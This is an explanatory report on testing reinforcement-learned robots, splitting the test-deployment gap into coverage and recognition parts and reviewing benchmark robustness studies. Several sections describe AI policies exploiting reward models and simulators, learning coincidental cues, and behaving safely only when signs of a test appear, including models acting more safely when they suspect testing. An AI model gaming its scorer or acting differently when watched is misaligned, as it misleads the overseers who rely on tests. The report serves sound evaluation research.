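# Evaluating how reinforcement-learned robots behave in deployment: unannounced tests and the gap between test and real behaviour

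## What is being measured, and two ways a test can mislead

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses and acts through a body, real or simulated, such as a robot arm, a delivery robot or a self-driving car. Its policy is the rule that turns what it senses at each moment into its next action. Engineers once wrote most of these rules by hand. Many now come from reinforcement learning (RL), in which the agent tries actions, a program scores the results with a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. Before the agent starts work in a factory or a hospital, people test it and rely heavily on the result when deciding whether to deploy it. The agent may then behave differently at work than it did in the test, and this difference is called the test-deployment gap.

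### Policies, controllers and episodes

Developers train most RL policies in robotics for one task on one body, such as keeping a four-legged robot upright, and they do this largely in simulation. A vision-language-action model (VLA) can handle a wider range of tasks. It takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the commands that move the robot. Developers usually train a VLA on recorded demonstrations first and may refine it with RL afterwards. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review of the field, excludes from its definition any model that only picks from a list of ready-made skills. A general language or vision-language model that picks from such a list ("go to room 12", "open the drawer") is a language-model controller, and those skills may themselves be RL policies or VLAs.

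A single robot can contain several learned parts, and a test result applies to the whole system. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a research roadmap, collects the success rates that different groups have published for one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on one robot benchmark. These rates range from 22% to 85%, depending on the software around the model and the rules of the test. To learn how a robot will behave in deployment, an evaluator has to test it with the same software, skills and body it will have there.

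The unit of testing is the episode (also called a trial or rollout), which is one attempt at a task from start to finish. The success rate is the number of successful episodes divided by the total number of episodes, so it depends on what counts as success. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a method for RL on robots, counts an episode as successful if the goal condition holds at any moment, so briefly lifting an object passes even if the robot then drops it. It also keeps the success signal away from the agent during training, which is sensible because agents can learn to collect reward without doing the task. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over as it put it down. Two called the episode a failure and the third called it a success.

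### What behaviour at work includes

In an invented example, a hospital has a fleet of 20 robots that carry medicines, linen and samples around its wards. Each robot does 200 errands a day, so the fleet does 4,000. Each errand is an episode, and it succeeds if the right item reaches the right place in time.

Task success is easy to count, but the count includes a robot that arrives on time by squeezing past a patient on crutches. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) criticizes task-completion rates because they mix safe success with success by unsafe means. Safety needs its own measure. One candidate is the unsafe-action rate, the share of episodes containing a hazard in which the agent carries out the hazardous action. This rate leaves out episodes without a hazard, so it can be much higher than the share of all episodes that go wrong in this way. If 40 of the day's 4,000 errands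 contain a hazard and the robots act unsafely in 4 of them, the unsafe-action rate is 10%, though only 0.1% of all errands went wrong in this way. In their pancake-flipping trials, Kress-Gazit and colleagues score "did the robot collide with anything?" separately from overall success.

Some conduct also goes unscored, such as where a ward robot waits between errands, whether it blocks a fire door while it waits, and whether it reports a dropped tray or logs it as delivered. In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando points to a less obvious omission, the human labour that keeps a robot going. A system can have few collisions while a trained engineer repeatedly restarts it, so he proposes reporting success achieved without human intervention. He also notes that a hospital robot may navigate a corridor well and still fail as a delivery service because of lift access, staff routines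 and congestion.

### Splitting the gap in two

Let x stand for the physical conditions of an errand, including the corridor, the people in it, the load, the light, and the state of the robot's hardware. Let c = 1 when there are signs that a test is under way, such as tape on the floor or a supervisor with a tablet, and c = 0 when there are none. Let m(x,c) be the expected outcome, which is the average over very many errands with the same x and c. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, m(x,c) is the chance of success.

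The testers decide how often each condition turns up in the test; call that share p(x). The hospital has its own shares, q(x). Then:

test score = Σ p(x) · m(x,1)

real performance = Σ q(x) · m(x,0)

Both the shares and the cues change between the first line and the second. To separate their effects, bring in a third quantity, the score the robots would get in a test that had the hospital's mix of conditions and still looked like a test: Σ q(x) · m(x,1). Subtract it from the test score, add it back, and regroup:

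test score − real performance = Σ (p(x) − q(x)) · m(x,1) + Σ q(x) · (m(x,1) − m(x,0))

The first sum is the coverage gap, which arises because the test sampled different conditions from those on the wards. The second is the recognition gap, which arises because the robots act differently when there are signs of a test, even if conditions are otherwise the same.

Suppose 90% of test errands run through clear corridors and 10% through crowded ones. The robots succeed on 95% of errands in clear corridors and 60% in crowded ones, so the test score is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%. The real wards are busier, with 40% of errands in clear corridors and 60% in crowded ones, so the expected success rate there is 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 60 = 74%. Suppose also that the robots succeed 5 points less often, in either kind of corridor, when nothing marks the errand as a test. Real performance is then 69%. Of the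 22.5-point gap, 17.5 points come from coverage and 5 from recognition. At 4,000 errands a day, the hospital would have 1,240 failures a day instead of the 340 implied by the test score.

| Success rate | Signs of a test present | Signs of a test absent |
|---|---|---|
| Test mix (90% clear, 10% crowded) | 91.5% | 86.5% |
| Ward mix (40% clear, 60% crowded) | 74% | 69% |

The bottom right-hand cell represents the hospital's real conditions, and the evaluator starts in the top left. To move from the top row to the bottom, the evaluator has to sample more widely, by finding out how crowded the wards are and testing in that proportion. This lowers the score to 74%, which is still 5 points too high because every added errand comes with the tape and the tablet that show the robots it is a test. Moving from the left column to the right requires tests that the robots cannot tell from work. That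 change alone brings the score to 86.5%, which is still 17.5 points too high.

Repeating the original test a thousand times does neither. It measures the 91.5% very precisely, but that is the wrong number. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats an adequate sample as only one of three requirements for inferring behaviour in deployment from a test, along with representative conditions and evidence that a pass reflects more than "having learned to pass".

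The repairs to the robots differ too. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) makes a parallel point with a model that predicts whether a person has a job. The model was 70% accurate on data from West Virginia, the state it was trained on, and 61% accurate on data from Maryland. If Maryland has more of the kinds of people for whom the model predicts poorly, reweighting the West Virginia data may be enough. If similar people have different chances of employment in the two states, the developers may need new data from Maryland.

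### Where the split comes from, and an arbitrary choice inside it

Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, trace this two-term split to the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa. In 1955 she divided the difference between two populations' death rates into a part due to their make-up, mainly age, and a part due to different death rates among people of the same age. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) applies the same split to machine-learning models whose performance drops when the setting changes.

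Kitagawa's problem also arises here, because the size of each part can depend on which change one makes first. The order does not matter in the example above, because the missing cues lower performance by 5 points everywhere. If they instead lowered it by 10 points in crowded corridors and not at all in clear ones, real performance would be 68% and the gap 23.5 points. Changing the mix first, as in the formula, would split the gap into 17.5 points of coverage and 6 of recognition. Removing the cues first would split it into 22.5 and 1, because crowded corridors were rare in the test. Kitagawa's two-part method averages the two splits, and her three-part method reports the overlap separately.

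Changing the mix first seems the better convention for judging a robot. The recognition gap is then the gap that would remain if the sampling were perfect, measured on the errands the hospital actually has.

### Deciding what belongs to the conditions and what to the cues

The physical conditions, x, include the robot's sensors and hardware as well as its surroundings. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates changes in sensing, changes in how the hardware executes the policy, and changes in how the world responds to an action. On the wards, these might be a smeared lens, a policy compressed to run on a cheaper chip, and a wet floor.

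Signs of a test are harder to isolate. A supervisor in the corridor is both a cue and an obstacle, so a fair comparison would put a person of the same size, without a tablet, in the same spot. Some errands look like tests whoever sets them, such as a request to leave morphine in an unlocked cupboard. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion that the task arouses from suspicion that the surroundings arouse. If the same tasks come up equally often at work, the first kind arises there too, and the test remains a reasonable guide. That suspicion therefore belongs with x. The recognition gap covers cues that come with the testing and would be missing from the same errand on an ordinary day.

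A robot can behave differently in tests without understanding what a test is. If floor tape appeared in the camera images during training, its absence may be enough to degrade a camera-driven policy's actions. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines its measure as the difference in behaviour on the same task between test-like and deployment-like contexts, without any claim about awareness. A model can also detect that it is in a test and act no differently, as *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) points out, and its recognition gap is then zero.

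In practice, an evaluator risks mistaking the effect of an unrecorded change for a recognition gap. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy, trained on human demonstrations, from the same set of starting positions before and after their laboratory was reorganised. It succeeded in 13 of 20 runs before and none of 8 after. The starting positions matched, so something else in the physical conditions had probably changed. If the first batch had been the test and the second had been deployment, a careless evaluator would have attributed the entire drop to recognition.

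Scoring can also produce a false gap. If the testers count a late delivery as a failure and the ward's log counts it as a delivery, the two rates differ even when the robots behave identically. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore require the same scoring rule in both contexts. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* adds a useful check, which is to run the same comparison on harmless material where no gap should appear. If one appears, the measurement may be at fault.

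Cai and colleagues stress that one can compare behaviour under a given condition only if that condition occurs in both settings. If no test errand involved a broken lift, there is no m(x,1) for broken lifts until somebody stages a test with one.

### How large the two parts are, and how they can hide

There is plenty of evidence that changed conditions matter. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) observes that the standard test conditions of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, closely resemble the training conditions. When *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) changed the scene partway through a task, all fourteen policies in its main comparison succeeded less often. The success rate of π0.5, a well-known VLA, fell from 79.7% to 65.7%. There is much less evidence on whether robots recognise tests, though in *SayDo* (2026) three open-weight models controlling simulated robots acted unsafely less often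 in episodes where they expressed suspicion of a test in their reasoning.

A recognition gap is also easy to miss, because Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average pooled over both contexts cannot reveal one. For example, a robot that always succeeds when it sees signs of a test and never otherwise would score 50% over equal numbers of marked and unmarked errands. A robot that succeeds half the time everywhere would get the same score. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to keep separate records for marked and unmarked errands.

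For unsafe actions, the error has the opposite sign, because a test underestimates their rate when the robot behaves better under testing. In an example with made-up figures, Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a model that misbehaves in 5% of test episodes, when the permitted maximum is 10%. If the test context suppresses the behaviour by 20 percentage points, the true rate is 25%, so the model passes even though its true rate is well above the maximum.

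The two parts can cancel. Suppose the hospital had tested its robots in corridors about 14 percentage points more crowded than its own. The harder conditions would have lowered the test score by 5 points, the cues would have raised it by 5, and the test and field records would have agreed almost perfectly. If the wards had later become as crowded as the test corridors, the field score would have fallen about 5 points below the test score.

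## How reinforcement learning ties behaviour to the conditions of training and testing

RL changes a policy only through the rewards it earns during training. If two ways of behaving earn the same reward, training does not favour the one the developers wanted, even if the two would have very different results on a ward. Without the robot intending anything, a policy can therefore do well in training by exploiting a weakness in the scorer, following a cue that merely coincided with the goal, or relying on simulated physics that the real world lacks, and tests can add to the problem. Developers who discard every policy that fails a test keep all those that pass, including any that behave well only in the test.

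### Exploiting the scorer

The best-known example is a simulated robot hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which a person repeatedly watches two short clips of an agent and picks the better one. A program works out a reward function that would explain these choices, and RL trains the agent to maximise it. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which dealt with the problem.

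Rewards that engineers write by hand have the same weakness. Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Into My Arms*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to move a person from a bed to a wheelchair. In their baseline, the reward for transport depended only on how close the person got to the goal. On the longer version of the task, the robot carried the simulated person upside down by the ankles in one of five training runs and threw them into the air in two others. Only one run succeeded. Part of the fix was to give the transport reward only while chosen points on the robot stayed close to chosen points on the person.

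Developers increasingly leave the scoring to a visual reward model, which computes a score from camera frames and the written instruction. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, studied the effects of using RL to optimise a policy against such a score. The task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. A trial counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot did not do this but opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm beyond its starting position. They started with a policy trained by supervised learning and trained it further in simulation, in five runs against a reward model called Robometer and five against the simulator's own measure of task completion. They then tested the starting policy and the policies from three runs of each kind on a physical robot arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

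| Policy | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, physical robot | Wrong drawer, physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| After training on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| After training on true completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Both rewards raised success, but only Robometer made the robot open the wrong drawer much more often. On the physical robot, the two wrong-drawer rates differed by 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the direction of the difference is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had much the same effect in simulation.

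The explanation lies in how Robometer scored the starting policy's mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 1, it gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer episodes 0.61. The average over all episodes was only 0.32, because most failures made little progress and scored low. Luo and colleagues model the training as a search for high reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If π₀(τ) is the starting probability of an episode τ and r(τ) is its reward, the best policy under that penalty is

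π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · e^(r(τ)/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. While the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward exceeds the average over all episodes. Wrong-drawer episodes clear that bar almost as easily as successes do, so training turns feeble failures into both. A ward robot with this flaw would bring more of the right medicines and also more of the wrong ones, in place of errands on which it used to bring nothing.

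Robometer would have passed two common checks for a reward model. Success rose during training, and Robometer scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time. But it scored a random success above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure was high despite this because 352 of the 424 failures were of the feeble kind.

The damage is greater if the developers use the same scorer for the final test. A scorer that could not tell the drawers apart would have shown success on the physical robot rising from 19.1% to 41.7%, when true success rose from 10.8% to 17.5%. This error would appear even with perfect sampling and no clues that the robot was being tested, because the scorer would still miscount successes when the robot behaved the same in testing and deployment.

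Luo and colleagues also used their explanation to design a check that developers can run before training. It involves running the starting policy, labelling its failures, and seeing whether the reward model gives wrong-object episodes a higher average score than the episodes they could replace. The check's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, and the researchers made seven of them in advance. In one task, the robot had to stack a red cube rather than a similar decoy, in three arrangements. In the arrangement that the check flagged, training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%. In the other two, it reduced them from 18% to zero. The check takes 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. To fix the problem, the researchers redrew each simulated episode with the objects not named in the instruction back in their original places, and scored the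 redrawn version. With this change, the physical robot opened the wrong drawer 10.8% of the time, close to the result of training on true completion.

A reward model's score can also change with the wording of an instruction. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 16 models score 2,390 recordings of real robots from 1 to 5, using 21,673 paraphrases of the robots' instructions. They treated 1 and 2 as failure and 4 and 5 as success, and counted the recordings that received both verdicts under different wordings. When the paraphrases restated an action as a goal state, or a goal state as an action, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave both verdicts to 61% of recordings, GPT-5.1 to 30% and RoboReward-8B to 11%. These rates overstate the risk for any single instruction, since each recording had at least five paraphrases. A given paraphrase of this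 kind reversed GPT-5.1's original verdict about 10% of the time.

Newer general models may do better, but size alone did not help, and within the Qwen and Gemma families the larger models tended to be less stable. When Jeung and colleagues had models pick the best of 20 recordings, the less stable models generally picked worse ones. The researchers did not train a policy on any of these scores. A model that is stable under rewording can still fail to distinguish failure from success. RoboReward-8B was among the most stable models here, yet in the drawer study it gave wrong-drawer episodes the same average score as successes, 0.95.

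### Learning a cue that coincided with the goal

A policy can learn the wrong thing even from an accurate reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it always lay at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end, still avoiding the obstacles competently. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward during training, and going right appears to be easier to learn.

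Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a plain loss of skill. By their definition, it occurs when a policy earns little reward in new conditions but its behaviour there is more probable under a range of goal-seeking policies than under unoptimised ones. Because the agent still looks competent, ward staff might not notice a robot that carried medicine smoothly to the wrong bed, though they would soon notice one stuck in a doorway.

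A success rate can also hide the problem by looking like partial success. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent still got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. An evaluator needs to know how often a robot would succeed by accident before interpreting a middling score.

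More varied training helps if it varies the right feature. The CoinRun levels already differed widely in layout, but the coin was still always by the right-hand wall. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. A maze game required more variety. The agent had to find a piece of cheese that had been near the top right corner in training, and it kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. These results don't give a general rule for how much variety is enough.

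The cue can also be a feature of the target itself. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. In training, it had earned the same reward whether it followed colour or shape. The same ambiguity could arise in a hospital when a supplier changes the colour of a medicine box.

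These experiments used games and are several years old. Luo and colleagues found something similar in a current robot policy, though only in simulation. Before fine-tuning, their cube-stacking policy chose a cube by its position, so swapping the two cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. A coincidental cue in the task's surroundings produces a coverage gap, which testers will find only if they move the cupboard or change the box. If the cue is there because of the testing, as the floor tape is, it produces a recognition gap.

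### Exploiting the simulator

Simulators only approximate real-world physics. A survey called *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that a policy can perform very well in simulation by exploiting these approximations, and can then be dangerous to people near the real robot. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes an example from the 1990s, when some of the simulated creatures bred by Karl Sims swam at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts. The twitching made errors build up in the physics calculation, which gave the creatures free energy.

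Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, describe a recent case with a soft robotic fish. Their simulator works out thrust from the speed of the tail at each instant. If A is the size of the stroke and f the number of strokes per second, then

v = A · 2πf, and thrust ∝ v²

In the simulator, halving the stroke and doubling the frequency leaves the thrust unchanged, so a tiny, fast flutter produces as much thrust as a broad, slow sweep. A real fish gets its thrust from the vortices that large strokes create, but the simulator does not model these vortices. When the policy could command the motor directly, it learned to flutter. Limiting the motor's speed did not prevent this, because the policy made its strokes smaller and more frequent until it reached the same tail speed.

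Maloney and colleagues then passed the policy's commands through a generator that could not exceed the frequencies at which they had measured the real fish. Without further tuning, the resulting policy brought the fish within 5 cm of a stationary target on 11 of 22 attempts in an outdoor pool. They expected, but did not show, that the flutter would fail in real water.

Some simulators are neural networks that learn from recordings. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports an attempt to rebuild such simulators for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, from 10,000 rows of data that included no falls. The networks predicted unseen recordings accurately. The single-network versions predicted that policies trained inside them would fall in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes. Those policies fell in all 80 episodes when physics, rather than the network, determined what happened next. In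 the paper's words, RL "finds the region where the simulator is wrong in the policy's favour". A test inside the training simulator would therefore have shown almost no falls.

Unlike the drawer experiment, neither study compares an exploiting policy with a sound one on the physical robot. The exploitation is well documented, but there is less evidence of its effects on hardware.

### Selection by the test itself

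A test can shape behaviour even if nobody uses it for training. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an experiment by a researcher named Ofria on digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. He wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Each time a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. The organisms' copying rates held steady for a while and then began to climb.

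Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared, and they copied quickly everywhere else. He changed the test so that its inputs matched the random mix in the normal environment. This helped, but the organisms then evolved to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up copying. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of surviving the test, and if it survived it could use them to copy faster afterwards. The random inputs had removed the cue, but a single short test could still miss behaviour that occurred only part of the time. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates during the organisms' normal lives and deleting any that copied faster than their ancestors.

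*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of process to the evolution of weeds that look like crops. People pull out the weeds they recognise, so the lookalikes survive without any reasoning by the weeds. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, by contrast, people deliberately wrote software to detect the test.

Selection could work on robots in the same way. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate policies for the ward robots. Five keep a safe distance from patients everywhere, five do so only where there is tape on the floor, and 90 never do. If every test takes place on a taped floor, ten policies pass, and half of those are unsafe on the wards. The test removes 90 bad policies, but it also increases, from 5% to 50%, the share of policies that behave safely only when tested. This requires only that the candidates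 vary and that tests visibly differ from work. However, the digital organisms are a toy case, and extending the result to robots is an inference.

### Imitation and RL in vision-language-action models

Developers still train VLAs mainly by having them imitate recorded demonstrations, as Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*. Imitation learning has no score to maximise, so it does not directly push a policy to find flaws in a scorer or simulator. The policy can still learn to rely on coincidental cues. If the medicine is in the left-hand cupboard in every demonstration, the policy may simply learn to go left. Developers who select imitation-trained policies by their test results also run the same risk as with any other policy.

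RL lets a policy practise in situations that the demonstrations left out. *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026) describes trials on a real robot after RL in simulated scenes. The imitation policy picked up a knife but dropped it once it entered an unfamiliar state, while the RL policy placed the knife on a cutting board. However, when an eraser slipped from the RL policy's grip onto a pen, the policy moved the pen, went back to the eraser and ran out of time. A policy trained in simulation can also learn to exploit errors in the simulated physics, but its training need not rely on a flawed visual scorer, because a simulator can read the positions of objects directly.

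Some groups replace the hand-built simulator with a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot's actions will lead to, often as video. *HaWMPO* (2026) points out that errors build up over long predictions and can produce events that would not happen, and *WoVR* (2026) warns that the policy can exploit them. The learned simulators for ANYmal D carry the same danger. According to *WoVR+* (2026), existing methods address at most one aspect of this training's reliability at a time. If a second model scores the predicted video, the policy can exploit that model as well.

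RL on the physical robot avoids simulator errors, but it still needs a way to score each attempt. Zhai and colleagues use a model that compares two camera images and estimates how much closer the second is to the goal. Using this model, they raised a VLA's success rate from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes on four real manipulation tasks, and human help during training brought it up to 100%. *Large Reward Models* (2026) also reports improvements on real robots with rewards from a vision-language model, including a policy that learned to put a toy giraffe inside a bowl instead of next to it. These are substantial gains for little robot time. But in Zhai and colleagues' system, the reward model also decides when a task is complete, so an evaluator would want a person or a separate sensor to confirm the successes.

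Mistakes that a policy learns through imitation also matter once RL begins. In the drawer experiment, training against Robometer amplified a mistake that the supervised policy already made. Luo and colleagues used small policies built for a single task, so it is not yet known whether large VLAs respond the same way.

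## What benchmark scores leave out, and how to sample working conditions

Most published scores for vision-language-action models (VLAs) come from standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that any laboratory can run. A benchmark's designers choose the test conditions, which may have little in common with those in a hospital, so the benchmark is likely to miss conditions that a robot would meet there. To narrow this coverage gap, an evaluator has to find out which conditions the robots will meet at work, and how often.

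### How little a standard benchmark varies

The LIBERO benchmark simulates a robot arm doing tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. It has four suites of ten tasks, each with 50 fixed starting states. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best open models succeed in 93% to 98% of episodes. However, developers train these models on demonstrations of the same tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that each test task keeps the instruction, objects, surroundings and success rule of a training task. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and the differences are too small to see.

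A policy can therefore score well by repeating memorised movements, and Zhou and colleagues found signs of this when they altered the salad dressing task. The arm picked up alphabet soup when they put it in place of the dressing and left the instruction unchanged. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. The arm also made nearly the same movements as before when they replaced the instruction with strings such as "xxx".

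The headline result is a fall in success from over 90% to 0.0%. Moving the objects or altering the task caused the steepest fall, though some models kept part of their ability. With moved objects, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded in the suite that varies the goal, while π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven features of the tests, one at a time, and measured the success rates of ten VLAs. The table gives the percentages for four of them.

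| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | RIPT-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 97.5 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 58.3 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 36.7 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 80.1 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 87.9 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 90.4 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 73.8 |
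| Object layout | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 76.5 |

Changes to the camera viewpoint and the arm's starting pose lowered scores the most. RIPT-VLA was refined with RL, yet its scores are within three points of OpenVLA-OFT's in every row. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but it gives no sign that RL made the policy more robust.

The scores for reworded instructions are fairly good, but only because the instructions often have little effect on what the robot does. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction altogether, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the suite that varies the objects, and got much worse only on the suite of long tasks. When they asked for a different object from the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero. A ward robot with this flaw would fail when a nurse asked for a different item from the same shelf,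 even though it had passed a test that rephrased its usual errands.

### Changes in the robot itself

A robot's hardware also changes during its working life. People knock its cameras, its calibration drifts and its gripper pads wear down. Cui and colleagues left every LIBERO task alone and changed only the hardware and its set-up, in eleven ways and at five levels of severity. For the angle of the main camera, the mildest level was a twist of 2 degrees and the most severe was 25 degrees. Eight models completed all four suites, with these pooled results:

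| Severity | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 93.2% | 91.4% | 84.5% | 76.7% | 59.1% | 50.9% |

The models had different weaknesses. When the main camera was in a new position, X-VLA succeeded in 29.5% of episodes, averaged over the five levels, and π0.5 in 74.2%. When the calibration between camera and arm was wrong, X-VLA succeeded in 96.8% and π0.5 in 75.1%. A hospital where cleaners often knock the cameras might therefore prefer π0.5, while one where calibration often drifts might prefer X-VLA.

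Training against one kind of change did not help much with others. OFT-Plus has the same architecture as OpenVLA-OFT but was also trained on the changes in LIBERO-Plus. It did better than OpenVLA-OFT when the main camera moved (78.7% against 59.0%), but about the same when the calibration was wrong, which leaves the camera images unchanged.

A single benchmark score can hide differences in how models perform when conditions change. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language-action models (VLAs) under 22 kinds of change to camera images, instructions, the arm's sensed position, motor commands and surroundings. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both scored 95.00% on the unchanged tasks, but under the changes GR00T-N1.7 scored 57.38% and AVA-VLA scored 49.67%. CogACT scored a point lower than AVA-VLA on the unchanged tasks but almost nine points higher under the changes.

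### Whether the altered tests are fair

These tests may be harsher or stranger than real work. No nurse will ask a robot for "xxx", and a technician would probably notice a camera misaligned by 25 degrees.

Cui and colleagues made sure no condition was impossible by checking that either one of the models or a controller that knew about the fault had solved it. Zhou and colleagues limited the size of their changes and avoided combinations that might make a task infeasible. Mild changes can also cause failures. In Chen and colleagues' tests, adding even the mildest distracting text to the instruction left OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA with less than 2% of their normal success rate. Unrealistic tests can be informative too. Tests with nonsense instructions show that the words have little influence on the arm, which helps explain why it later fetches the wrong object.

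The objection is right about the average scores, though. Cui and colleagues' five levels average 72.5% if each counts equally. If a site's hardware is at level 1 for 80% of errands, level 2 for 15% and level 3 for 5%, the same measurements give 0.8 × 91.4 + 0.15 × 84.5 + 0.05 × 76.7 = 89.6%. Both figures are correct, but only the second accounts for how often each level occurs at the site. Chen and colleagues count all 22 kinds of change equally, and ten affect the camera images while two affect the surroundings, so their average depends partly on how many kinds they listed under each heading.

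The tests can also be too easy, because they mostly change one thing at a time. A hospital robot may have to deal with a smeared lens, a crowded corridor and an unusual request on the same errand.

Two tests of what sounds like the same fault can disagree. Cui and colleagues added noise to the gripper position reported to the policy, and success barely changed (93.1% against 93.2%). Chen and colleagues added noise to the gripper's reported position and angle, and their models kept on average only 39% of their normal success. Both groups tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. The difference may come from the amount of noise or from how each program adds it. Cui and colleagues also added 2 cm of noise to the motor controller's own estimate, which makes the arm move wrongly, and OpenVLA-OFT's success fell from 96.0% to 47.0%. A claim that a robot is "robust to sensor noise" is of little use unless it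 states how much noise was added and where.

### Listing what varies at the site

The published lists of factors are a good place to start. Besides the LIBERO variants, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, point to a general taxonomy for robot manipulation by Gao, Belkhale and colleagues. An evaluator can go through such lists with the people who work at the site, cross out whatever stays constant there, and add whatever is missing. For the ward robots, the result might look like this:

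| Kind of factor | Examples in the LIBERO variants | On the wards | Where to find frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and layout | Moved targets, extra objects | New packaging, beds parked in corridors | Stock records, observation |
| Instructions | Paraphrases, typing errors, distracting text | Abbreviations, a nurse changing her mind | Records of staff requests |
| Sensing | Camera position, blur, lighting | Smeared lens, night lighting | Camera recordings, cleaning records |
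| Hardware and control | Calibration, delayed commands, worn pads | Worn wheels, low battery, weak wireless signal | Maintenance and network logs |
| People | None | Crowds, crutches, children | Observation at randomly chosen times |

The last row may matter most on a ward, but none of the four LIBERO variants includes it, because they simulate an arm working alone. An evaluator who only copied a published list would leave it out.

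### Estimating frequencies and choosing levels

The next step is to estimate how often each condition occurs. Before the robots arrive, human porters do the errands, and their job records show what they carried, where and when. The records rarely show how crowded a corridor was, so an observer has to check in person. The visits need to cover nights and weekends in proportion to the errands done then. If the observer comes only during visiting hours, the corridors will look busier than they usually are.

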